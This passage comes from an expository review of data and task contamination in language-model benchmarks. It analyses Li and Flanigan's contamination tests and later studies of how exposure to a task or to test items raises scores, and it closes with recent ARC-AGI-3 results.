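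Invention does not explain all the results, because Davinci-003 and GPT-3.5-turbo failed on StrategyQA, NLI4Wills and CREPE, even though those prompts also describe the format. Perhaps the models had never seen these tasks, or perhaps it is harder to write a question with unstated reasoning steps or a legal will with a matching statute. Running the same test on a few invented tasks would help distinguish these explanations, but Li and Flanigan report no such control.

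The test also misses known cases. Alpaca could not produce sentiment examples although its tuning data contained eight, and Vicuna could not produce QNLI examples although its data contained 28. Extraction did find contamination for Vicuna on the two versions of NewsMTSC, which Li and Flanigan note their search had missed. But they had no search pattern for four of the datasets, including these two, so they had not really searched for those examples.

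### Exact matches on Spider

The last method needs a task with open-ended answers, because a model can match a label such as "yes" by chance. Li and Flanigan used Spider, a 2018 dataset in which the model turns a question about a database into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. The prompt normally includes the database's schema, which lists its tables and columns, but they left it out. A model that was not trained on the database should not be able to give the names of its tables, so if it reproduces the reference query exactly, they conclude that the query was in its training data.

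They ran this test on a sample of Spider's training set and on its full development set. Later models produced more exact matches. They then put the schema back and measured how often each model's query gave the right result. Across the twelve models, accuracy correlated strongly with the number of exact matches. The paper's text gives the correlation as R = 0.88, but the plot's caption gives R² = 0.88. The match counts would account for 77% of the variation in accuracy by the first figure and 88% by the second.

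Their appendix gives an example of the test in which the question is "how many singers do we have?", the prompt ends with the word `SELECT`, and the expected output is `SELECT count(*) FROM singer`. A model could guess this query without having seen it, because "how many" translates into `count(*)`, the question mentions singers, and database designers often use the singular for a table's name. Guessing won't always work, because another Spider database has a table with a plural name, `continents`. But the plots show no more than about 60 matches for any model, out of roughly a thousand questions in the development set, and easy questions like this one could account for a fair share of those matches.

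General ability could also produce the correlation. A model that has learned a lot of SQL from manuals and public code will be better both at guessing conventional names and at writing correct queries when it has the schema. Because the twelve models differ in size, age and tuning, comparing them cannot separate the effect of general ability from that of memorised answers. Li and Flanigan concede that they could not determine how much contamination improved performance.

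Li and Flanigan call the method a membership inference attack, the usual name for a test of whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that such a test is convincing only if its false positive rate is known, that is, how often it would flag a model that had not trained on the text. Nobody outside the company can measure this rate for a large commercial model, because that would require retraining the model without the text.

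Zhang and colleagues accept a few exceptions. A publisher could add a random nine-digit number to an article before putting it online, then rank all billion possible numbers by how readily the model predicts them. If the publisher makes an accusation only when the true number is in the top k, the chance of a false accusation is at most k divided by a billion. Spider's creators planted no such numbers. Zhang and colleagues also accept long passages reproduced word for word, which they argue a model would almost never produce by chance, but a four-word query is too short to qualify.

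Even a longer match does not prove that a model was trained on the text. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained language models from scratch and collected 50-token passages (a token is a word or part of one) whose second half the model could complete exactly from the first. When they deleted these passages from the training data and trained new models, the new models still completed about 40% of them. Some of these had near-copies elsewhere in the data, and others followed a predictable pattern such as counting. When they also removed partial overlaps, the figure fell to about 1%. Near-copies are not much of a problem for Li and Flanigan, who count any example of the task as exposure. Predictable text is a problem, because a model might produce a query like `SELECT count(*) FROM singer` without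 having seen any examples of the task.

### A dataset kept off the web

In *Investigating the Impact of Data Contamination of Large Language Models*, Ranaldi, Ruzzetti and colleagues (2024) give better evidence that GPT-3.5 had been trained on Spider. They wrote a comparison dataset, Termite, with ten new databases and 202 questions, and distributed it encrypted so that web crawlers would not pick it up. To check that Termite was no harder than Spider, they asked ten people who knew SQL to choose the correct query from three options. These people averaged 91% on Spider and 94% on Termite, although recognising a correct query is easier than writing one.

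Ranaldi and colleagues then hid a quarter of the column names in each table and asked GPT-3.5 to fill them in. It recovered 33% of them for Spider and 13% for Termite. Li and Flanigan's test lacked a control like Termite, where the 13% shows how many names the model can recover by guessing alone. Within Spider, it recovered none of the names in several databases and all of them in two. It recovered 78% for concert_singer, which appears to be the database behind Li and Flanigan's example. So the model may well have seen that database, even though the example query does not prove it.

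GPT-3.5 also wrote better queries for Spider, except on the hardest questions. In a further test, Ranaldi and colleagues removed the sample data and the declared links between tables. They expected this to reduce a model's performance less if it had memorized the databases.

| Difficulty | Spider, full information | Termite, full information | Spider, links and data removed | Termite, links and data removed |
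|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90.1% | 74.0% | 91.1% | 62.0% |
| Medium | 77.2% | 67.1% | 72.7% | 63.7% |
| Hard | 48.8% | 28.3% | 48.7% | 22.7% |
| Extra hard | 30.9% | 31.1% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

Ranaldi and colleagues' results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that contamination is the main reason for the higher scores on Spider. Accuracy varied widely between databases, and a rough calculation from the published spreads suggests that the gaps on easy and hard questions are only just significant at the 95% level and the gap on medium questions is not. The second test is harder to interpret. Its largest effect is a 12-point drop on Termite's easy questions. Missing links between tables cannot be the cause, because an easy query by definition uses only one table. The cause might be the missing sample data, or the drop might be noise, since Termite has only about 50 easy questions.

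GPT-3.5 seems to have remembered column names, which come from database files that contain no questions or reference queries. This is not quite task contamination, which Li and Flanigan define as exposure to an input paired with its answer. It also weakens their statement that "there must be contamination" if a model produces the right table or column name. The web is full of SQL questions with answers, so GPT-3.5 had already met the kind of task in Termite. The comparison between Spider and Termite therefore estimates the advantage of knowing Spider in particular.

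### One success in 51

Li and Flanigan combined release dates with task example extraction by taking the 56 post-collection pairs of model and dataset and excluding the five for which the model could produce training examples. Only one of the remaining 51 pairs showed a statistically significant improvement over the majority baseline, either zero-shot or few-shot. That pair was davinci-001 on NewsMTSC-RW, one of the two news sentiment datasets. The result suggests that these models could rarely beat the majority baseline on classification tasks they had not seen.

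Li and Flanigan do not list the 51 pairs. The breakdown below is calculated from their extraction results and scores, and significance at the 99% level was rechecked using the size of each test set.

| Models | Post-collection pairs | Significant wins | Pairs set aside after extraction | Significant wins among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci-002, davinci-003, GPT-3.5-turbo | 12 | 3 | 5 | 0 of 7 |
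| davinci, davinci-001 | 14 | 1 | 0 | 1 of 14 |
| Seven open models | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| All | 56 | 4 | 5 | 1 of 51 |

The five excluded pairs are FOMC with each of the three strongest models and NewsMet with two of them. All three FOMC pairs were significant wins. Li and Flanigan were right to remove the five pairs if producing examples is a sign of exposure, and they had separate reasons to suspect that FOMC had leaked. But if it is a sign of ability, they removed the successes of the most able models. Restoring the five pairs raises the success rate from 2% to 7%, which is still low.

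The choice of models matters more. Thirty of the 51 pairs come from open models with about 7 billion parameters, which often failed to beat the baseline on old datasets too. The three strongest models contribute seven pairs. All three failed on NLI4Wills and CREPE, and davinci-002 also failed on NewsMet. Whatever makes NLI4Wills and CREPE difficult therefore accounts for six of the seven failures.

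Some modest gains may not reach significance because the test sets are small. To be significant at this level, a score has to exceed the baseline by about 5 points on NewsMet (554 test items) and about 7 on NLI4Wills (255). Davinci-002 beat the NewsMet baseline by 4.7 points, so that result counts as a failure. But only nine of the 51 pairs beat the baseline at all, so larger test sets could have added at most eight successes at the observed scores.

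The majority baseline is hard to beat when one label dominates. A model that correctly classified 70% of the CREPE questions with false assumptions and 70% of those without would have some skill at the task, but its 70% accuracy would still fall below the baseline. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 69.3% on CREPE zero-shot, and accuracy alone does not show whether it had such skill.

Li and Flanigan's wording also changes between the two versions. In the AAAI version, they say the result applies to tasks "with no possibility of task contamination". In the body of the December 2023 version, they write "without demonstrated possibility", though the abstract and conclusion keep the stronger phrase. Only the weaker phrase fits their methods. They say that a failure to extract examples is not evidence that they were absent from the training data, and 31 of the 51 pairs involve models that could not follow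 the extraction prompt at all. For those pairs, the release date is the only reason to think the model had not seen the task, and it cannot rule out similar examples from elsewhere, such as labelled opinions about people in the news, which might have helped davinci-001 to its one success.

The AAAI version omits the count of 51 and the full tables of scores, so its readers need the earlier version to check the result. The news site The Decoder kept the qualification when it reported the finding, describing tasks "without detectable task contamination", but at least one later summary called the tasks uncontaminated.

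## Whether exposure to a task is a fault in the evaluation, and how much it raises scores

Li and Flanigan could not determine how much task contamination had raised scores, and their comparison of Alpaca and Vicuna with LLaMA included only six cases with known examples. Later researchers measured the effect by themselves adding task examples to models' training. They disagree about whether such exposure is a fault in the evaluation.

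### The dispute over the definition

Suppose a developer trains a model on the SST-2 training set of labelled film-review sentences, then tests it on SST-2 sentences outside that set. Li and Flanigan call this task contamination and do not count the score as zero-shot. Outsiders cannot check closed models for such training, so Li and Flanigan conclude that these models are not trustworthy baselines for zero-shot or few-shot claims.

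Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, count a leak as contamination only if it gives a signal for the correct label of at least one test item. They call what a model learns from other examples of the task "prior task understanding" instead, and they point out that training on one part of a dataset and testing on another is ordinary practice. But they agree with Li and Flanigan that learning from such examples may violate the assumption behind a zero-shot score.

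Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, consider such training acceptable or at least unavoidable. Their term "training on the test task" covers any use of knowledge about an evaluation task during training, including choosing pretraining data by its effect on benchmark scores, even if no task examples are used. They compare the practice to altitude training, which the organisers left open to everyone after the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. They are concerned that some models have had more of this preparation than others, a hidden difference that confounds comparisons between them.

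Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026) take the strictest view in *When Benchmarks Leak*. They count training data as "domain-level contamination" if it comes from the same distribution as the test, even when it contains no test items, and they regard the resulting gain as inflation. By contrast, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in a footnote to *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, assume that if leaked items improve a model's answers to other items, the improvement is generalisation and needs no correction.

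These verdicts differ largely because people use scores for different purposes. A company that wants to sort film reviews needs to know how accurately a model labels new ones. If training on SST-2 improved that skill, the higher score is a fair measure of it. A researcher may want to know whether the model could learn an unfamiliar task, such as sorting complaints by a newly invented scheme, from eight examples. The SST-2 score is poor evidence of that ability, because the model had already trained on far more than eight examples. For that purpose, exposure to the task is a fault in the evaluation even if the model never saw the test items.

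One could object that a model doesn't need to learn new tasks if developers can train it on every common one. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) accept this as a valid position but ask developers who hold it to say so openly. They also doubt that covering many known tasks would be equivalent in practice to handling unfamiliar ones.

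### Newer and older models at equal compute

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated how much of the apparent progress between models came from preparation for the test. They tested 56 base models, which had been pretrained but not separately fine-tuned, on GSM8K and on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic and professional subjects. The models had 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They split the models into those from before and after November 2023 because around then developers' reports began to mention practices such as adding instruction data to pretraining. Moving the date by a few months did not change the findings.

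They then fitted this equation to the scores:

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

A is a model's accuracy, and r is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 0.25 for a question with four options. C is the compute used in pretraining, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The threshold c is the point on the logarithmic scale where accuracy starts to rise above chance, and α is the rate at which it rises after that. N is 1 for a model trained after November 2023 and 0 for an older one, and ε is random noise. Two models with the same compute differ only in θN and the noise, so θ is the average advantage of the newer models.

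Newer models were ahead by 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same task data and tested them again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 maths problems with solutions. The difference shrank to about half a point on each test and was no longer statistically significant. The older models gained much more from the extra training, as one would expect if the newer ones had already had similar training.

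Accuracy after fine-tuning still rose steadily with compute, so the models had not simply reached a ceiling that could hide real differences between them. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also reproduced the original gap by fine-tuning only some copies of the older models. These copies gained 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K over the untouched versions, and the advantage disappeared when both groups received further task training. The causal interpretation still depends on the assumptions that fine-tuning after pretraining has much the same effect as task data mixed into pretraining, and that the amount used was enough to make earlier differences irrelevant.

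Leaked test questions could also give newer models an advantage. To separate this effect from that of practice at the task, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge (grade-school questions) and HellaSwag (common sense). Both normally use "cloze" scoring, in which the prompt doesn't list the options and the evaluator checks which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation. The researchers reformatted the questions in the style of MMLU, with four lettered options, but kept their content the same.

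| Benchmark | Gap between newer and older models, cloze | Gap, multiple choice | Gap, multiple choice after shared fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The gaps are in percentage points, and only the two in the middle column are statistically significant. The converse test gave the same result, since the newer models' lead on MMLU almost vanished when the evaluators switched it to cloze scoring. If these models had memorised the answers, they should have had some advantage under cloze scoring too. They therefore seem to have been better at answering multiple-choice questions without knowing more about the subjects at the same compute. The evaluators could not run such a test on GSM8K, where models could learn much more than a format from 600,000 worked solutions.

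Every MMLU prompt in this study included five solved examples, but these evidently did not make up for the older models' lack of exposure to the task. All the Pythia models scored at chance on MMLU, yet after fine-tuning they followed the same trend as the Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 families. A model that scores at chance on an unfamiliar test may therefore have more relevant knowledge than its score suggests. This applies to many of the failures on newer datasets that Li and Flanigan counted, especially those of the smaller open models.

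The effect is large enough to change which model looks best. In a longer version of the paper, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2024) report that the shared fine-tuning moved models by an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking, and one by 21.

### Training on other items from the same test

A more direct way to measure task exposure is to train one copy of a model on the test items and another on different items of the same kind. Palavalli and colleagues did this with GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019. They divided each dataset into three equal parts, the third of which was the test. They first trained some copies on the second part and others on the third, then fine-tuned every copy on the first.

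Spiesberger and colleagues used Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model with public training data. They trained it on half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves. Chai and colleagues mixed benchmark items into the fine-tuning data of Mistral 7B and compared the resulting model with a copy fine-tuned only on general instructions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in each study.

| Model and test | Without the added items | After training on other items | After training on the test items |
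|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages) | 41.8 | 52.4 | 53.4 |
| GPT-2 Large, CBT (questions about children's books) | 19.4 | 44.2 | 52.1 |
| Olmo 3, MuSR (murder mysteries) | 66.0 | 87.3 | 87.9 |
| Olmo 3, ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 36.9 | 43.4 | 48.4 |
| Olmo 3, MBPP (short Python programs) | 46.4 | 48.8 | 63.0 |
| Mistral 7B, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 26.9 | 86.1 | 97.6 |
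| Mistral 7B, MMLU | 40.6 | 47.5 | 89.2 |

For Mistral, the last column comes from a different sample of questions, on which the comparison model scored 28.7 on TruthfulQA and 45.1 on MMLU.

Exposure to other items from the same benchmark produced most of the gain that exposure to the test items did on SQuAD, MuSR and TruthfulQA, but less than a fifth of it on MBPP and MMLU. A likely reason is that the MuSR stories all come from the same kind of underlying logic tree, and TruthfulQA repeatedly rewards rejecting the popular answer, so what a model learns from some items helps it with the rest. Less carries over on MMLU and MBPP because each MMLU question needs a different fact and each MBPP problem needs a different program.

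Palavalli and colleagues found even smaller differences in summarisation. On SAMSum, a dataset of chat conversations, ROUGE-L (a measure of overlap with a reference summary) was 25.8 without the extra data, 26.4 with conversations outside the test set and 27.0 with the test conversations. The GPT-2 results probably understate the effect of a first exposure, because even the baseline copies had trained on one part of the dataset.

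The MuSR result is the clearest case of task exposure raising a score without memorised answers. Spiesberger and colleagues had searched Olmo 3's training data and found nothing resembling the MuSR stories. After training, the model did equally well on stories it had seen and on those it had not. It improved by 21 points on MuSR's kind of mystery, but its score on TrueDetective, another benchmark of detective mysteries, went from 28.3 to 27.7. Whether the model got better at the task therefore depends on how broadly the task is defined, and Li and Flanigan had difficulty saying where one task ends and another begins.

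Part of the improvement may have come from the step-by-step solutions in the training examples, which were written by Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model that scored 91.6% on the same mysteries. When trained on solutions from the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, Olmo 3 reached 82.5% overall. Ordinary web text would rarely contain such thorough solutions.

The other two Olmo 3 experiments gave weaker results. Training on rewritten ZebraLogic puzzles hardly helped on either half, and one type of rewriting lowered accuracy on both to about 28%. Olmo 3 was a poor subject for that test because its original training data already contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles. On MBPP, exact copies mainly helped with the problems the model had trained on, whereas reworded problems with new solutions raised accuracy to 55.1% on the seen half and 53.6% on the unseen half. They also raised the score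 on HumanEval, a different programming benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%. Spiesberger and colleagues describe the MBPP scores as somewhat noisy, with unexplained differences of about 6 points between the halves.

Even heavy exposure to a task does not guarantee skill at it. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on text that included many copies of the test set of MATH, a collection of competition problems. With about 100 copies, scores on the original problems rose sharply, but accuracy was nearly zero when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. The models were small and the problems hard, so the models apparently memorised solutions without learning how to solve the problems.

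### Smaller doses

In ordinary training, a model would see task examples mixed with a great deal of other text. Spiesberger and colleagues tried to imitate this by fine-tuning Olmo 3 and Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, on 10,000 examples, including 500 rewritten MuSR stories based on half of the benchmark. They trained a second copy of each model only on clean data.

| Model and half of MuSR | Before fine-tuning | Clean data only | With rewritten MuSR stories |
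|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, seen half | 44.0 | 51.2 | 66.4 |
| Olmo 3, unseen half | 41.6 | 48.8 | 54.4 |
| Qwen3, seen half | 39.2 | 48.0 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3, unseen half | 41.6 | 59.2 | 52.0 |

On the seen half, both models beat their clean counterparts by 15 to 18 points. (The paper's text puts the gain for Olmo 3 at 12 points, which does not match its tables.) On the unseen half, Olmo 3 scored 5.6 points higher than its clean counterpart, and Qwen3 scored 7.2 points lower than its own. With 125 stories in each half, those differences are only seven and nine answers, too few to distinguish from chance. The experiment is therefore evidence that exposure to rewritten test items raises scores at this dose, but the effect of exposure to the task alone remains uncertain.

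Both models also started below 50%, which is odd because each mystery has two suspects, so guessing would be right half the time. Some of the later improvement may come from giving a valid answer more often.

It is also doubtful that the dose was realistic. Spiesberger and colleagues chose it after estimating that about 4 in 10,000 training texts were equivalent to a given MBPP problem. Their appendix gives a far lower rate, at most one in a million. The estimate also comes from simple programming exercises, which are much more common on the web than MuSR's murder mysteries.

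### What each remedy can correct

Publishing the training data is the most direct way to let others find out what a model has seen. The makers of Olmo 3 listed ZebraLogic among their evaluation benchmarks, and outsiders found copies of its puzzles in the training data only because that data was public. The search was still laborious, and Spiesberger and colleagues could process all of the fine-tuning data but only 1% of the pretraining data. To catch reworded problems, they compared texts by numerical representations of their meaning and had a language model judge the closest matches. They found a match for 77.5% of problems from Codeforces, but they used a loose standard, under which two problems were related if seeing one could help solve the other.

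Searching a model's training data can establish that it was exposed to a task, but cannot by itself determine how many points to subtract from its score. A search can also make a developer that releases its training data look worse than one that doesn't. For this reason, Spiesberger and colleagues warn against treating Olmo 3 as unusually contaminated.

Evaluators can use newly released tests to guard against contamination without access to a model's training data. But as the comparisons by release date showed, models still benefit from practice when the new problems are of a familiar kind, and new kinds of task are hard to match in difficulty to older ones. The protection is also temporary, because developers can train on a task once it is public.

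Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend giving every model the same task training before evaluation, which corrects for differences in exposure that nobody can detect. This is useful for choosing the model that is the better starting point for a given job. But after a model has trained on 100,000 practice questions, its score is no longer zero-shot or few-shot, so the method cannot test whether the model learns new tasks from a prompt. It also requires suitable task data and the ability to fine-tune each model. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used about 10,000 hours of processor time for fine-tuning and about 400 for evaluation.

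Two other proposals adjust the score of a model that has already been exposed. Wei, Li and colleagues propose that a developer add some test items to the training data at known rates. These items show how strongly the model responds to memorised text, which helps estimate and discount memorised answers elsewhere in the test. The method intentionally leaves any benefit of task exposure in the score. Chai and colleagues instead make small changes to the numerical form of each prompt, so that the model behaves more like a less exposed reference model. They aim to remove the benefit of task exposure too, which makes sense only if one regards that benefit as inflation.

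### Current models on new tasks

A new problem can belong to a familiar kind of task. OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that its model GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem about networks of points and lines. The model could not have memorised a solution that nobody had found, but textbooks and papers contain many worked examples of theorem proving.

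ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize foundation launched in March 2026, comes closer to testing whether a model can learn something new. (It is unrelated to the ARC Challenge questions above.) ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes it as a test of adapting on the fly to unfamiliar interactive environments. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) explains that the models aren't told the rules or the goal and have to work them out by playing.

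Much of GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent inability to learn these puzzle games came from the way the test was run. OpenAI found that the scores tripled when the model could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. The original low scores, alongside the model's success in mathematics, had seemed to show a sharp divide between familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

Newer models score far higher. In September 2026, ARC Prize reported a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in its standard set-up, which lets a model choose which notes to carry forward. The same model scored 99.9% with an adapter for the provider's own system, according to an EconoTimes article of October 2026. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with such an adapter by December.

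These scores are hard to reconcile with the idea that language models succeed only on tasks they have practised. They are not conclusive, because ARC-AGI-3 had been public for about six months when GPT-6 Astra's score appeared. The evaluators used games that were not openly available, which guards against memorised solutions, but a developer could still have trained a model on the public games or similar ones.
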